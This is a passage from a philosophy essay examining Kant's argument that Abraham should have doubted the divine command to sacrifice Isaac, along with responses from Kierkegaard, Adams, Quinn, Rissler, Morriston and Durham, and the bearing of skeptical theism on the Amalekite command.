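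Scholars also disagree about what Kant thought conscience does. Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, report that most interpreters, including Thomas Hill, Allen Wood, Jens Timmermann and Owen Ware, think that for Kant, conscience judges actions as well as judgements. On this view, conscience judges whether I did what I believed I ought to do, even if I was wrong about my duty.

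Knappik and Mayr object that people can be wrong about this too, because they misremember what they did and deceive themselves about why they did it. They argue that Kant changed his mind around 1790. In his earlier lectures, conscience judges actions and can err, whereas in his later writings it judges only the person's own moral thinking. The texts do not all fit this reading neatly, since *The Metaphysics of Morals* also describes conscience as an inner court that judges a person's actions. Knappik and Mayr conclude that, even on their own reading, Kant claimed infallibility for too much.

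Di Giulio agrees that conscience judges the person who is judging, and connects its infallibility with honesty. If the inquisitor professes to be certain when he isn't, he is lying, and no one lies by innocent mistake. This explains why Kant is so severe with him. But Di Giulio also quotes Kant's remark that people pretend to have convictions, even to themselves, until the pretence gradually becomes real persuasion. After twenty years of passing sentences, an inquisitor might no longer find any doubt when he looks for it. Kant would blame him for having silenced his doubts, but his conscience would probably not stop him from condemning another heretic.

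### Putting numbers on the comparison

A person can compare certainties without claiming to be completely certain of anything. The following illustration uses invented figures.

Suppose that, before hearing any voice, a father thinks there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a good God will command him to kill his child, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will hear a false but equally convincing voice, perhaps because of illness or a trick. He then hears a voice give this command. If these are the only two explanations, the false voice is 100 times as likely as the genuine one, so he should think the chance that the command is genuine is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

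The result changes if he starts out less sure that a good God would never command this:

| Prior credence that a good God commands the killing | Prior credence in an equally convincing false voice | Credence that the command is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Just over 99% |

The credence he needs before he should obey depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly killing is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, he should obey only if his credence is above 0.99. At exactly 0.99, obeying carries a 1% chance of the worse mistake and refusing carries a 99% chance of the lesser one, so the two risks balance. The father in the second row is a hundred times more open to the idea that God might command such a thing, but he still should not obey.

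Moral fallibility affects the first column. A father who thinks his view of killing might be wrong has some reason to raise that figure, but he would have to raise it to about 1 in 100 to justify obeying. Few people who admit they make moral mistakes think a good God is that likely to tell them to kill their children.

Signs affect the second column. Suppose a particular sign accompanies every genuine command but only 1 in 100 false voices. If the father in the first row sees this sign, his credence rises from about 1% to 50%. If he then sees another such sign, independent of the first, it rises to just over 99%, and he should obey.

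A believer might also think that refusing God is the worse mistake. If refusing God were more than 100 times as bad as wrongly killing a child, a 1% credence that the voice was God's would be enough to justify obeying it. Someone who reasoned like this would have to obey almost any convincing voice that claimed to be God, even though about 99 in 100 such voices would be false.

Kant's rule forbids an act that the person doubts is permissible, regardless of how large the doubt is or what refusing might lead to, so he does not weigh risks in this way. If Abraham is completely certain that the killing is wrong and that God never commands wrong acts, then his credence that God has commanded it is zero, and no number of wonders can raise it. The father in the illustration, by contrast, gives way after two. But he can refuse without defending Kant's claim to certainty, as long as he thinks false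 voices are much more common than genuine commands to kill children.

### Whether Abraham expected Isaac to live

Kant assumes that Abraham meant to kill his son. Palmquist and Rudisill dispute this in an imaginary trial in which Kant prosecutes, Reason presides and they defend Abraham. They accept Kant's moral principles but argue from the evidence in Genesis that Abraham did not break them.

God had promised that Abraham's descendants would become a great nation. Isaac, born in Sarah's old age, was the only son through whom this could happen, and he had no children yet. According to Palmquist and Rudisill, Abraham concluded that Isaac could not die, so the sacrifice was as harmless as a magician's trick with an assistant. This would explain why he told the servants that both of them would come back, and why he did not protest. Abraham had argued with God to spare the wicked city of Sodom,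 and he would hardly have done less for his own innocent son.

This makes good sense of Abraham's character and gives him better evidence than Kant's footnote does, because Isaac's birth had fulfilled a prediction. But that is a reason to trust the speaker who made the promise, and Abraham has to decide whether the same speaker is now telling him to kill the child on whom the promise depends. The apparent contradiction between the promise and the command is a reason to suspect an impostor, as it was for the man of God from Judah.

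Abraham would also have to be extremely confident that the knife would not kill Isaac. If his credence is 0.9 that the promise came from God, and 0.9 that God would then keep it by preventing Isaac's death, his credence that Isaac is safe for this reason is only 0.81. A surgeon who operated on a healthy child at those odds could not defend himself by saying he had expected the child to live. Palmquist and Rudisill may clear Abraham of intending to murder his son, but he could still be accused of recklessness and of tying up a boy who had no idea what was happening.

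### Kierkegaard's defence of Abraham

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard thought that defences of this sort made Abraham's choice too easy. He published *Fear and Trembling* in 1843 under the name Johannes de Silentio, a fictional author who admires Abraham but says he cannot understand him.

Johannes contrasts Abraham with the tragic heroes of Greek and biblical stories. The Greek king Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. His people can understand this terrible act because he puts his duty as a king above his duty as a father. Both are ethical duties, and by "ethical" Johannes means what applies to everyone and what a person can justify to others. Abraham serves no public purpose, and Johannes says that by ethical standards he is willing to murder Isaac.

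If Abraham is nevertheless right, there must be what Johannes calls a "teleological suspension of the ethical". *Telos* is Greek for an end or purpose, and the phrase means that a person sets aside an ethical duty for a higher end that lies outside ethics. The duty does not disappear. Abraham must go on loving Isaac, because otherwise killing him would not be a sacrifice.

The higher end is Abraham's relationship with God, to whom he has an absolute duty. In Kant's view, people serve God by doing what morality requires of everyone. Johannes reverses this for Abraham, whose duty to God comes directly from God and determines how much weight his other duties have. Abraham still has a duty to love his son, but his duty to God can override it.

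This is also why Abraham cannot explain himself. He can speak, but Sarah, Isaac and the servants could accept only a justification that appealed to a purpose they share, and he has no such purpose to offer. If he said that God was testing him, they could not see why that made the killing right. Unlike Agamemnon, whose people can weep with him, Abraham has nobody who can share his decision. He avoids lying to Isaac by answering that God will provide the lamb, but he reveals nothing to the boy.

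Johannes finds Abraham's hope even more astonishing than his willingness to give Isaac up. Robert Adams (1990), in *The Knight of Faith*, examines the part of the book leading up to the suspension of the ethical, where Johannes says that Abraham believes "by virtue of the absurd". Adams argues that the absurdity is mainly practical. Abraham must use all his strength to renounce Isaac and, at the same moment, be ready to receive him back with joy. Johannes could renounce Isaac, but says he would have found it awkward to get him back.

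On this account, Abraham has faith that God will not demand Isaac, but must also believe that he is losing him. Adams cites Johannes's remark that everything would have been spoiled if Abraham had noticed the ram before he drew the knife. The confident father whom Palmquist and Rudisill defend would have had nothing to renounce. Adams also objects on ethical grounds to expressing devotion to God by giving up a beloved person, who is likely to suffer as a result.

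### Where Kierkegaard and Kant disagree

Johannes names Hegel rather than Kant as his opponent, but his argument applies to both. He maintains that if ethics is the highest standard, then Abraham is lost, and people who praise him as the father of faith should call him a murderer instead. This is a problem for those who want to honour Abraham and also believe that nothing can override morality, but not for Kant, who is willing to condemn Abraham. To persuade Kant, Johannes would need an independent reason to think that Abraham was right, but he relies instead on the reader's reverence for Abraham.

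Kant and Kierkegaard also focus on different conditions for obedience. Kant's footnote is about whether the command came from God, while Kierkegaard's defence is about whether God may command such a killing. A person could agree with Kierkegaard that God has the right to suspend any duty, and with Kant that nobody can be sure enough that the voice is God's to kill on its orders. Such a person would refuse, and would regret it only if the voice turned out to be God's.

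*Fear and Trembling* assumes, as Genesis does, that God really spoke. Johannes knows how dangerous the story is without that assumption. He imagines a man who hears a sermon praising Abraham and goes home intending to sacrifice his own son. The preacher rushes over and asks what devil has possessed him, without noticing that the man is only copying Abraham.

Johannes says that a real Abraham loves his son more than himself, is in anguish, and does not look for followers. These signs resemble Gerson's tests of the visionary's character and have the same weakness, since a man who is ill could show all of them. Johannes does not judge Abraham by the outcome, because Abraham had to act before he knew it. He says that only the individual can determine whether he is a knight of faith, the book's term for someone like Abraham, or is undergoing a temptation. Locke had asked what grounds such a person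 has apart from the strength of his conviction, and Johannes does not provide any.

Abraham's silence makes the difficulty worse. The trainee can telephone her supervisor, and even Samuel had a priest to ask. If Abraham cannot tell Sarah or the servants what he has heard, they cannot question it, and he loses the most ordinary way of discovering a mistake.

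## The Purka clan and the man who cannot doubt: Adams, Quinn, Rissler and Morriston

The Purka clan's goddess demanded human sacrifices, a demand like the one Abraham faced. The clan refused and apparently left her for another god. Robert Adams approves of their choice in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), his main defence of divine command theory. In *Responses* (2002), a set of replies to the book's critics, he interprets the clan as accepting that a supernatural being commanded the sacrifices but concluding that such a being could not be a loving God.

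Kant thought Abraham should have doubted who was speaking. If Adams is right, the Purka had no such doubt and judged the goddess by what she asked for. Someone who believes in a single, perfectly good God would instead conclude from the same evidence that the order came from somebody else. Either way, the cruelty of the command counts against the speaker's claim to obedience.

### Why a cruel goddess cannot create duties

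Adams is a divine command theorist, yet he can consistently praise people who disobeyed a deity, because he doesn't think that power alone gives anyone the right to command. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, starts from ordinary obligations, which he thinks arise when another person demands something of us within a relationship that we have reason to value. The members of an orchestra, for example, have to turn up because the other players rely on them. But people also make bad demands on one another, so human demands cannot settle what is morally right. The demands of a supremely good and loving God would be good enough to do so. Adams concludes that an act is morally wrong if it goes against such a God's commands.

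The goddess was not good or loving, so her demand created no more duty than a gang leader's would. Adams also identifies God with the standard of excellence, which other things meet to the extent that they resemble God. Morriston (2009) explains in *What if God commanded something terrible?* that a being who was not loving and wise could not fill this role. Philosophers also dispute whether an atrocity would become obligatory if God did command it. Morriston (2015) presses this possibility as an objection to divine command theory in *‘Terrible’ divine commands revisited*. In *What if God commanded something horrible?*, Kremers defends the theory.

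Adams's theory is about what goodness and obligation are, and he gives a separate account of how people find out what is good. People could recognise water long before chemists discovered its composition, and in the same way they can recognise cruelty without any theory of why it is wrong. They learn moral concepts and beliefs from parents and others, and become able to revise these beliefs and disagree with their teachers. Adams thinks believers and unbelievers largely share these practices. So he can say both that God's commands make cruelty wrong and that people may use what they know about cruelty to judge whether a command is God's.

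### A fallible test with no replacement

Adams asks believers to take a "critical stance" towards all ethical questions. In his view, God's commands are always right, but human beliefs about them can be wrong, and confusing the two is idolatry. Believers may be strongly attached to some of their moral beliefs, but should be ready in principle to consider arguments against any of them, and against the belief that God has told them to do something.

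Yet Adams also holds that if a purported command seems abhorrently evil, the hearer should infer that it did not come from God. This seems to exempt the hearer's moral judgment from the critical stance. If a father's horror at killing his son could be mistaken, why should he rely on it to judge whether the command came from God?

Adams answers that the father has nothing better to decide with than his own sense of the good. Signs and scriptures need interpretation, and a person who interprets them without a sense of the good has, he writes, "no adequate or humane way of discerning which signs are from God". The father's sense of the good may be unreliable, and he should check it against any other evidence he finds, but he would gain nothing by discarding it.

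The sense of the good that Adams has in mind draws on experience, innate tendencies, childhood training and other people's beliefs, and, for a religious person, on scripture and tradition. A Christian who rejects a voice telling her to kill is therefore relying partly on what her religion has taught her. Adams adds that if God's purposes are at work in the world, it is no accident that human moral beliefs tend to be roughly right, and sound moral judgement is itself a kind of revelation.

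This changes the comparison on which the fallibility argument rests. God is a better judge than the hearer, but she has to weigh a voice that may not be God's against a conscience that God may have helped to form, rather than God's judgement against her own. Either could mislead her, and she can't work out which is more likely to do so from God's infallibility alone.

A content test can also protect mistaken moral beliefs from correction. A slaveholder might believe God has told him to free the people he owns, but find the command monstrous because he grew up thinking of them as his children's inheritance. If he trusted his outrage, he would dismiss the command.

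Morriston explains how Adams can allow for commands like this. A believer may accept a surprising new duty if she can imagine that a loving and wise God might require it. The slaveholder can do this, because he knows what mercy is and has seen how the people he owns suffer. It is much harder to imagine such a God requiring the ritual killing of a child. Morriston also takes Adams to hold that no purported revelation could make it reasonable to overturn one's whole moral outlook. People can therefore correct their moral beliefs a few at a time, using the others to judge each correction.

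The test still works badly for people whose moral sense is severely corrupted. Adams requires a sense of the good that is "at least largely sound", and a slaveholder who felt no pity might be sure that his was. But he would be no safer if he ignored his moral sense and obeyed every voice that claimed to be God's, since one might tell him to treat his slaves worse.

### Quinn's objection

Philip Quinn, another defender of divine command theory, thought that Adams had sided with Kant too quickly. Quinn agreed that there are things God would not command. According to a review of his *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that a theist can deny that God could command just anything, because the idea of God is that of a morally perfect being. But he thought that people could still have good reason to believe that God was commanding something that seemed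 wrong to them. Denying that the command was God's was only one way to resolve the conflict.

Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, applies this to the sacrifice of Isaac. Three claims about the story cannot all be true:

1. God commanded Abraham to kill Isaac.
2. It was wrong for Abraham to kill Isaac.
3. Nothing that God commands is wrong.

A divine command theorist has to keep the third claim. Kant's solution is to deny that there was such a command, and Kierkegaard's, as Quinn presents it, is to deny that the killing was wrong for Abraham. Adams prefers Kant's solution, but Quinn argues that Adams has not shown it is better. Quinn doesn't need to prove that Abraham was right, because if the two solutions are equally good, Adams has no grounds for telling a believer to choose Kant's.

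Quinn also found a gap in Adams's defence of the third claim. According to Adams, an act could be both obligatory and wrong only if God both commanded and forbade it, and God would not do this because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Quinn replied that this assumes that a requirement to kill and a requirement not to kill combine into a single requirement to do both. Philosophers call this step agglomeration, and some reject it. A woman who makes one promise to be in Paris at noon and another to be in Rome at noon will break at least one of them, but it is less clear that she ever had a duty to be in both cities at once.

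Adams replaced the assumption with a simpler one, that it is unreasonable to impose contradictory requirements on someone at the same time. He also thought he should perhaps have called his chapter "Abraham's Problem" instead of "Abraham's Dilemma". In a true moral dilemma, a person does wrong whatever they do, but Adams thinks Abraham has a right course open to him and that the difficulty is knowing which it is.

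Quinn's main objection uses Adams's own picture of God. Adams describes God as transcendent, meaning that God's goodness goes far beyond what humans can grasp. In a phrase that he and Quinn discuss, the Good "screams with the hawk and laughs with the hyenas". Quinn thinks that believers in such a God should expect at least a few genuine commands to be shocking. His view has some merit, because a believer who was never disturbed by God's commands might wonder whether she had made God up to suit herself.

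### The prophet may be blind

Adams does not go quite as far as Quinn, but he agrees that genuine divine commands can be disturbing and can contradict long-accepted moral beliefs. He even grants that if a prophet called for the revival of human sacrifice, the prophet's opponents might in principle be the blind ones. But he thinks God's transcendence suggests "no less strongly" that the prophet is blind, because a God who is hard to understand is hard for prophets to understand too.

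He makes a similar point about the hawk and the hyenas. Their screams and laughter do not fit neatly into human ethics, but people who find something divine in them are responding to a beauty or sublimity in the world. So even the thought that God is beyond our moral categories appeals to us through our sense of the good.

Adams's reply removes one argument for obeying the prophet, that he may be right because God's ways are mysterious, but it does not prove him wrong. If God's mysteriousness were the only consideration, there would be no reason to favor either the prophet or his opponents. But the opponents also have their horror at killing an innocent person, which is evidence, though fallible.

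Quinn's prediction is also compatible with Adams's advice. Suppose that 10,000 people have sincerely reported that God told them to kill someone, and that five of them were right. Then Quinn is correct that there have been a few genuine commands. But someone who knows only that he is one of the 10,000 should put the chance that his own command is genuine at 1 in 2,000. If all of them followed Adams's advice, five people would fail to do what God wanted, and 9,995 would avoid a pointless killing. A God who wanted the five to obey could have given them better evidence than the rest.

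The comparison is different for a shocking command to give up only what is one's own. A rich man who believes that God has told him to give away his fortune may be mistaken, but he will not have killed anyone. Adams also does not rule out every command that someone might call a human sacrifice. He thinks that what an act means to the people involved can make a purported command more or less credible. A nurse who feels that God is calling her to treat plague victims, and who expects to die of the plague, might see this as sacrificing her life. It is far easier to believe that a loving God would invite her to do this than that he would ask her to kill a patient as an offering.

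### What Adams will not decide in advance

In his book, Adams declined to say what people should do if they received a sign that they could not credibly interpret as anything but God's command to offer an otherwise unnecessary human sacrifice. Quinn questioned this refusal, and in his reply Adams separated three questions:

1. When should people disobey a supernatural being because they have concluded that it cannot be a loving God?
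2. When should they conclude that a loving God really has commanded a human sacrifice?
3. If they were certain that a loving God had commanded one, should they carry it out, and would they?

Adams approves of the Purka clan's decision to abandon their goddess, but he doesn't think believers should work out beforehand what evidence would make them abandon God. He thinks that would be presumptuous, and perhaps a way of giving up their faith early. He also thinks it presumptuous to decide what evidence would force them to conclude that God wanted a human sacrifice, because that conclusion, if false, would be deeply insulting to God. A wife might likewise be insulted if her husband listed the evidence that would convince him she was a poisoner, even if he assured her that he had found none of it.

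He finds it hardest to say whether believers should decide what they would do if they were certain. His theory seems to imply that they would have a duty to obey, and in the book he had suggested "trusting obedience" without fully endorsing it. But he is inclined to leave this question open too, partly because treating it as one that needs an answer hardly honours God. He also thinks that anyone in such a horrendous situation would be right to distrust a decision they had made before experiencing it.

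His last reason is that the Bible contains precedents for arguing with God. In Genesis 18, Abraham bargains for the people of Sodom, and in Exodus 32, Moses persuades God not to destroy the Israelites for worshipping a golden calf. Adams suggests that a person who received a terrible command should perhaps also begin by arguing, in the hope that it was not God's final decision. He thinks it would be presumptuous to set a limit on how long they should keep arguing.

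This is good practical advice because it gives the hearer an option besides obeying or refusing. Further conversation might reveal that the command was a test or that the hearer misunderstood it, and a short delay usually does far less harm than a mistaken killing.

Adams's distrust of advance decisions is less convincing. A person who hears a voice telling them to kill may be ill, exhausted or deceived. In that case, their earlier judgement, made when they were well, is more reliable. Some people with recurring mental illness write instructions for their own treatment for this reason. A mother who resolves never to harm her child on the orders of a voice, however convincing, has a safeguard for when she can no longer trust her own thinking.

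### Rissler's rule for someone who is certain

Under Adams's content test, people should infer that an abhorrent command is not God's, but some people might be unable to believe that it isn't. Rissler (2002), in *A psychological constraint on obedience to God's commands*, argues that such a person should obey. Adams holds that God is the standard of goodness, that this goodness exceeds human understanding, and that every moral belief is open to criticism. Rissler argues that Adams should therefore take seriously the possibility that a good God might command something that only seems abhorrent.

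Rissler calls Adams's test an "ought-to-is" constraint. The hearer reasons from the belief that an act ought not to be done to the conclusion that God does not command it. Rissler accepts this reasoning for people who are unsure whether the speaker is God, but holds that those who remain certain of it after reflection should reason in the other direction, from God's command to the conclusion that they ought to obey.

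He uses "certainty" to mean the psychological state of someone who has done their best to doubt that a good God is commanding the act and has found that they cannot. This person may not have heard or seen anything. Morriston describes a modern Christian who believes that God is loving and has told people to love their neighbours. She would think a command to torture children so improbable that God could convince her of it only by acting directly on her mind. Rissler assumes that God could do this.

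The person must also be able to conceive that God has a good purpose, but need not be able to conceive what it is. A patient can believe that a surgeon has a good reason for removing part of a healthy bone without being able to imagine that reason. Morriston thinks this requirement is too easy to meet, because a person need only remember how little humans know compared with God.

Rissler makes an exception. Suppose God told a woman to do everything she had considered evil and avoid everything she had considered good. She would have no idea of goodness left with which to understand the claim that this command was good. The same would be true if God denied the basic principles that underlie all her moral judgements. In either case, she should conclude that God is not good and that she has no obligation to obey.

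This exception fits Kant's point about the Holy One of the Gospel, but it could also permit terrible acts. Morriston takes Rissler to allow a particular exception to the rule against torturing children, while perhaps forbidding obedience to a command that everyone torture them as standard practice. The line between the two is hard to draw. If a man can believe that God has an unknown good reason for him to torture one child, he can presumably believe the same about a second and a third, and he could make a great many exceptions this way while keeping his general principles.

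Rissler also holds that other people should try to stop him. They have not received the command, so they should infer that he is mistaken or lying. He is justified before God but not before the ethical community. Morriston compares this with a 2006 speech by Barack Obama. Obama said that anyone who saw Abraham raise a knife over his son on a rooftop today would call the police, because they could not see or hear what Abraham saw and heard.

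The two halves of Rissler's view can both be true if the man has evidence that the others lack. A woman on trial for a burglary may remember spending the whole evening at home, while the jury has only a false witness and a misleading fingerprint. She is justified in believing she is innocent, even though the jury may be justified in convicting her. Rissler's man needs evidence comparable to her memory.

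### What Abe knows

Morriston tests the view on a man called Abe, who comes to believe that God wants him to torture children. Abe consults his pastor and then the other members of his church, who all say that it cannot be God and that he should see a psychiatrist or perhaps an exorcist. Abe thinks about this and is still certain. He concludes that God must have a good reason, and that in this case torturing children is a good thing for him to do.

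Morriston asks what Abe knows that his congregation does not. They know he is certain, because he has told them. They agree with him that God is good and sometimes has reasons humans cannot understand. Abe has no memory or argument to add. The only difference is that he cannot help believing that God wants him to do it.

Reasonable people sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as two jurors might after hearing the same witnesses, but this happens mainly when the evidence is finely balanced. Rissler himself says that the congregation should infer that the command is not God's. If their evidence points so clearly that way, Abe needs further evidence of his own to justify concluding otherwise.

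#### Consistency

Rissler defends the rationality of such a man, Abe, by pointing out that his beliefs end up consistent. At first Abe believes that God would never command anything abhorrent, that torturing children is abhorrent, and that God has commanded him to torture children. These cannot all be true, so he decides that torturing children would not be abhorrent this time.

However, he could also have restored consistency by deciding that the command was not God's, or that God was not good. Consistency requires him to give up at least one of the three beliefs, but which one he should give up depends on how well supported each is. Abe gives up the belief about torture, which nearly everyone he knows shares and which he has every reason to hold, to keep one for which he has no evidence.

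Morriston observes that even a madman can have consistent beliefs. Someone convinced that his neighbours are spies can explain their friendliness as cover and their ordinary jobs as a disguise. His willingness to reinterpret everything else to fit this one belief is a sign that something has gone wrong.

#### Possible reasons

A *defeater* is a consideration that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Abe's belief has an obvious defeater, since a good God is extremely unlikely to command torture. His only answer is that God is transcendent and might have inscrutable reasons for wanting it. Morriston replies that the bare possibility of such reasons cannot defeat a strong defeater.

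Suppose a driver believes that her tank is full, and then sees that the fuel gauge reads empty. Gauges sometimes break, but that possibility alone does not entitle her to set off across a desert. She would have a real reason to disregard the gauge if a mechanic had told her that morning that it was stuck, but Abe has no evidence comparable to the mechanic's report.

The appeal to inscrutable reasons does not favour obedience either. God might have such reasons for commanding torture, but might equally have them for allowing an illness to put the idea into Abe's head, or for wanting Abe to resist it. Adams's point about the blind prophet also applies here, because Abe cannot work out which possibility to act on from a mystery that leaves them all open.

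#### Certainty

When Rissler calls Abe certain, he is describing Abe's state of mind, not claiming that Abe has good grounds. A man with a severe phobia may be unable to doubt that a house spider is dangerous, but his inability to doubt it is no evidence that the spider is dangerous. Locke had already objected that enthusiasts offer only the strength of their conviction as support for it. Rissler adds that the person has tried to overcome the conviction and failed, but someone with a fixed delusion could report the same thing.

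In Rissler's scenario, God really has caused the belief. Morriston says that this might make a difference if Abe knew it, but Abe knows only that he cannot stop believing. If God has simply planted the belief in his mind, it is still irrational for him to hold it, even if it is true.

Morriston goes further and denies that God has commanded Abe to do anything. He thinks one person commands another only if the other can reasonably believe they have been commanded, a condition close to the one Jordan later illustrated with the sergeant's note in the tree. On this view, Abe might be right that God wants him to torture children but wrong that God has commanded it, so even a divine command theorist could say Abe has no duty to do it.

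#### Fallible moral intuition

Morriston thinks that moral intuition can be mistaken, just as people can be mistaken about other things. But he thinks we are about as unlikely to be wrong that intense, prolonged suffering counts against an act as we are to be wrong that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time.

This principle is more modest than Kant's claim that Abraham could be quite certain he ought not to kill his son. It holds that causing such suffering always counts against an act, but leaves open whether something could outweigh it. Morriston imagines a mad deity who will torture all ten-year-olds for eternity unless people cruelly sacrifice some of them. He allows that the sacrifice might then be right.

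Rissler could use this concession, because he supposes that God has a reason that outweighs the suffering. But the people in Morriston's example know what will happen if they refuse. Abe is certain that causing suffering counts heavily against torture, and he knows of no reason in favor of it, only that there might be one.

### Acting on a belief that will not go away

Rissler can reply that this criticism doesn't help Abe, because he could follow it only by believing that the command is not God's, and he has already tried and failed to believe that. A rule for people who cannot doubt should cover how to act given the belief they cannot give up. If Abe is certain that a perfectly good God wants him to act and that such a God could not be mistaken, refusing will seem wrong to him.

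But Abe may have more control over his actions than over his beliefs. A pilot flying through cloud can feel sure that the wings are level when the aircraft is turning, but pilots learn to follow their instruments even when the feeling persists. Abe could likewise give his car keys to the pastor, stay away from children and accept treatment, while still feeling certain that he was disobeying God. He has good reason to, because he knows that people with delusions feel as certain as he does, and that everyone he has consulted thinks he is deluded.

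Morriston thinks God should not blame or punish Abe if he cannot stop himself, since it is not Abe's fault that he has the belief. That would make Abe blameless, but it would not make the torture right or justify his belief in the command.

Rissler could also argue that a belief caused by God is as trustworthy as a belief can be, even if the believer can't prove where it came from, just as people rely on their memories without first proving that memory is reliable. But most people's memories agree with one another and with other evidence, and even a vivid memory should give way if photographs and several witnesses contradict it. Abe's belief is a single exception to everything else he knows about God, and Morriston knows of no reliable way of forming beliefs that could have produced it.

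### Evidence from a long relationship

Rissler has a better reply for Abraham than for Abe, because Abraham had known God for many years. Durham develops this argument in *The Father of Faith Rationally Reconstructed* (2022), though not to defend Rissler. Durham tries to explain how Abraham could have been justified in believing that God was speaking, when a father who said the same thing today would not be. The modern father's predicament is sometimes called the "modernized" problem of Abraham. *Kierkegaard and Evans on the problem of Abraham* (2011) also discusses it, and rejects a solution by the philosopher C. Stephen Evans.

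Durham imagines that in 1977 he gets a phone call from a lifelong friend, Godfrey Jobs, a fictional brother of Steve Jobs. They share old jokes, and Godfrey makes his usual terrible puns. Then Godfrey urges Durham to put his small savings into a new company called Apple. Durham would expect this sort of advice from a swindler, so it makes him less confident that the caller is Godfrey. But he was so confident to begin with that he still ought to believe the caller is Godfrey.

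Similarly, Durham accepts that the command to kill Isaac is strong evidence that Abraham is not dealing with God. But he weighs this against seven earlier events, including the plagues that struck Egypt when Pharaoh took Sarah, the destruction of Sodom and the birth of Isaac to elderly parents. He supposes that Abraham starts with odds of 10 to 1 that he knows God's voice, and that each event makes the odds ten times better, raising them to 100 million to 1. If the command then makes them a million times worse, they are still 100 to 1, a credence of about 0.99.

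Durham admits the result depends on the figures. If each event makes the odds only five times better, and the command makes them ten million times worse, Abraham's credence falls to about 0.07. Durham uses the numbers to illustrate how Abraham could be justified, and says his method cannot show which figures are correct.

The calculation also gives the past too much weight. The seven events are good evidence that Abraham had not been dealing with a cruel impostor all along, but it is much less clear that they show who is speaking this time. Before he brings in Abraham's history, Durham himself finds it quite plausible that a malevolent being has only now begun to imitate God. Eight genuine phone calls from Godfrey would not make it almost certain that the ninth was genuine, since a swindler might imitate Godfrey precisely because Durham trusts him.

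Durham answers that Abraham has learned what it is like to speak with God, as someone learns to recognise a friend's way of stressing certain syllables. This is evidence, even if Abraham cannot describe it to anyone else. However, people learn how well they recognise a voice partly by hearing imitations of it, and Genesis does not describe Abraham ever having to tell God's voice from a false one. Abraham also has no equivalent of Durham's option to hang up and call Godfrey back.

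A credence of 0.99 may not be enough to justify the killing either. If a father thought that wrongly killing his child would be 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing God, the risks would balance at a credence of about 0.99. Durham replies that it can be rational to act without certainty, as when someone pays a dollar for a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million. But he leaves open whether it would be immoral for Abraham to do so, and the person buying the ticket risks only their own dollar, while Abraham would be risking his son's life.

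Abraham may also have been able to imagine how the command could be good, which is more than Rissler requires. Durham thinks Abraham expected God to bring Isaac back to life. To show that this could matter morally, Durham describes space pirates who threaten to vaporise a boy called Ian unless his father poisons him. Future doctors can probably revive Ian if he dies of poison, but not if the pirates vaporise him, so it is permissible for the father to poison him. But the father is choosing the only way to save his son, whereas Isaac is in no danger unless Abraham obeys the command.

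Even if Durham's defence of Abraham succeeds, it does not support Rissler's rule as it stands. On Durham's account, Abraham is justified by a long history of evidence, which he would still have if he wavered. Abe cannot waver, but he has no such history. Rissler would have to replace psychological certainty with evidence that the hearer really has but cannot fully share.

Other people would still have to judge whether a man had this evidence. Durham imagines a deluded father called Schmabraham, who also reports years of divine promises and miraculous rescues. Abraham, unlike Schmabraham, really has spoken with God, but that does not help a neighbour who has only their stories to judge by. Durham says he would call the authorities if any father said God had ordered him to sacrifice his son.

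## The command to destroy the Amalekites: does humility about morality disable the test of content?

In 1 Samuel 15, the prophet Samuel tells King Saul that God wants him to attack the Amalekites, a neighbouring people, and kill every man, woman, child and infant, as well as their oxen, sheep, camels and donkeys. Samuel says this is because the Amalekites attacked the Israelites on their way out of Egypt. As Morriston (2012) points out in *Ethical Criticism of the Bible*, that attack happened hundreds of years earlier in the biblical timeline, so none of the people Saul is told to kill took part in it.

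Abraham had to decide what to do about a voice. A modern reader of 1 Samuel only has to decide what to believe about a text, and Morriston reports that most mainstream scholars doubt that the Bible's massacres happened as described. But it still matters to a believer whether God gave such an order, because she also looks to the Bible for what God wants from people now. Adams's content test would have her infer from the horror of the order that it was not God's. Her reasoning might go like this:

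1. A perfectly good God would order this only if he had a good enough reason.
2. I cannot think of a good enough reason.
3. So there probably isn't one.
4. So God probably did not order it.

Many philosophers who believe in God object when atheists move from the second step to the third in an argument of their own. If the objection is sound, the believer may have lost her grounds for rejecting the command.

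### Evils that God might have a reason to permit

The atheists' argument is the argument from evil. Maitzen's *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism* begins with a four-year-old boy in Michigan who died in 2010 after his mother's boyfriend tortured him for days. An all-powerful God could have stopped this, and a perfectly good God would have done so unless he had a good enough reason not to. Suggested reasons include the value of the man's free will, the attention the case drew to child abuse, and the boy's happiness in heaven. Each seems either too weak to justify the torture or achievable by an all-powerful God without it. Atheists conclude that there is probably no good enough reason, and therefore no such God.

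Skeptical theists agree that nobody can find the reason, but deny that this makes it likely that there is none. What a failed search shows depends on what one is looking for. A woman who glances into her garage and sees neither a car nor woodlice can conclude that there is no car, but not that there are no woodlice. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra used the term "noseeum inference" for concluding that there is no reason because one sees none.

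Most of the debate concerns Michael Bergmann's version of skeptical theism. He holds that people have no good reason to believe any of the following:

1. The possible goods they know about are representative of all possible goods.
2. The possible evils they know about are representative of all possible evils.
3. The connections they know about, where achieving some good requires permitting some evil, are representative of all such connections.
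4. The overall value they see in a complicated situation matches its real value.

Panchuk (2021), in *Has God Indeed Said?*, gives the example of her daughter, who as a toddler did not know about the diseases a vaccine prevents, or that preventing them required a painful injection. Adults may be as ignorant of God's reasons as the toddler was of her mother's.

This humility has limits. Rea, in *Skeptical Theism and the “Too Much Skepticism” Objection*, says that a skeptical theist can still be sure it would be evil for God to let a hundred people burn in a furnace so that someone else could enjoy a warm bath. He defines the position narrowly, as the claim that, for any evil that has actually occurred, nobody is justified in thinking that there is probably no reason that could justify God in permitting it. That claim is about what God permits, but Rea's critics argue that the humility behind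 it also affects what people can know about their own duties and God's commands.

### Whether a bystander has to help

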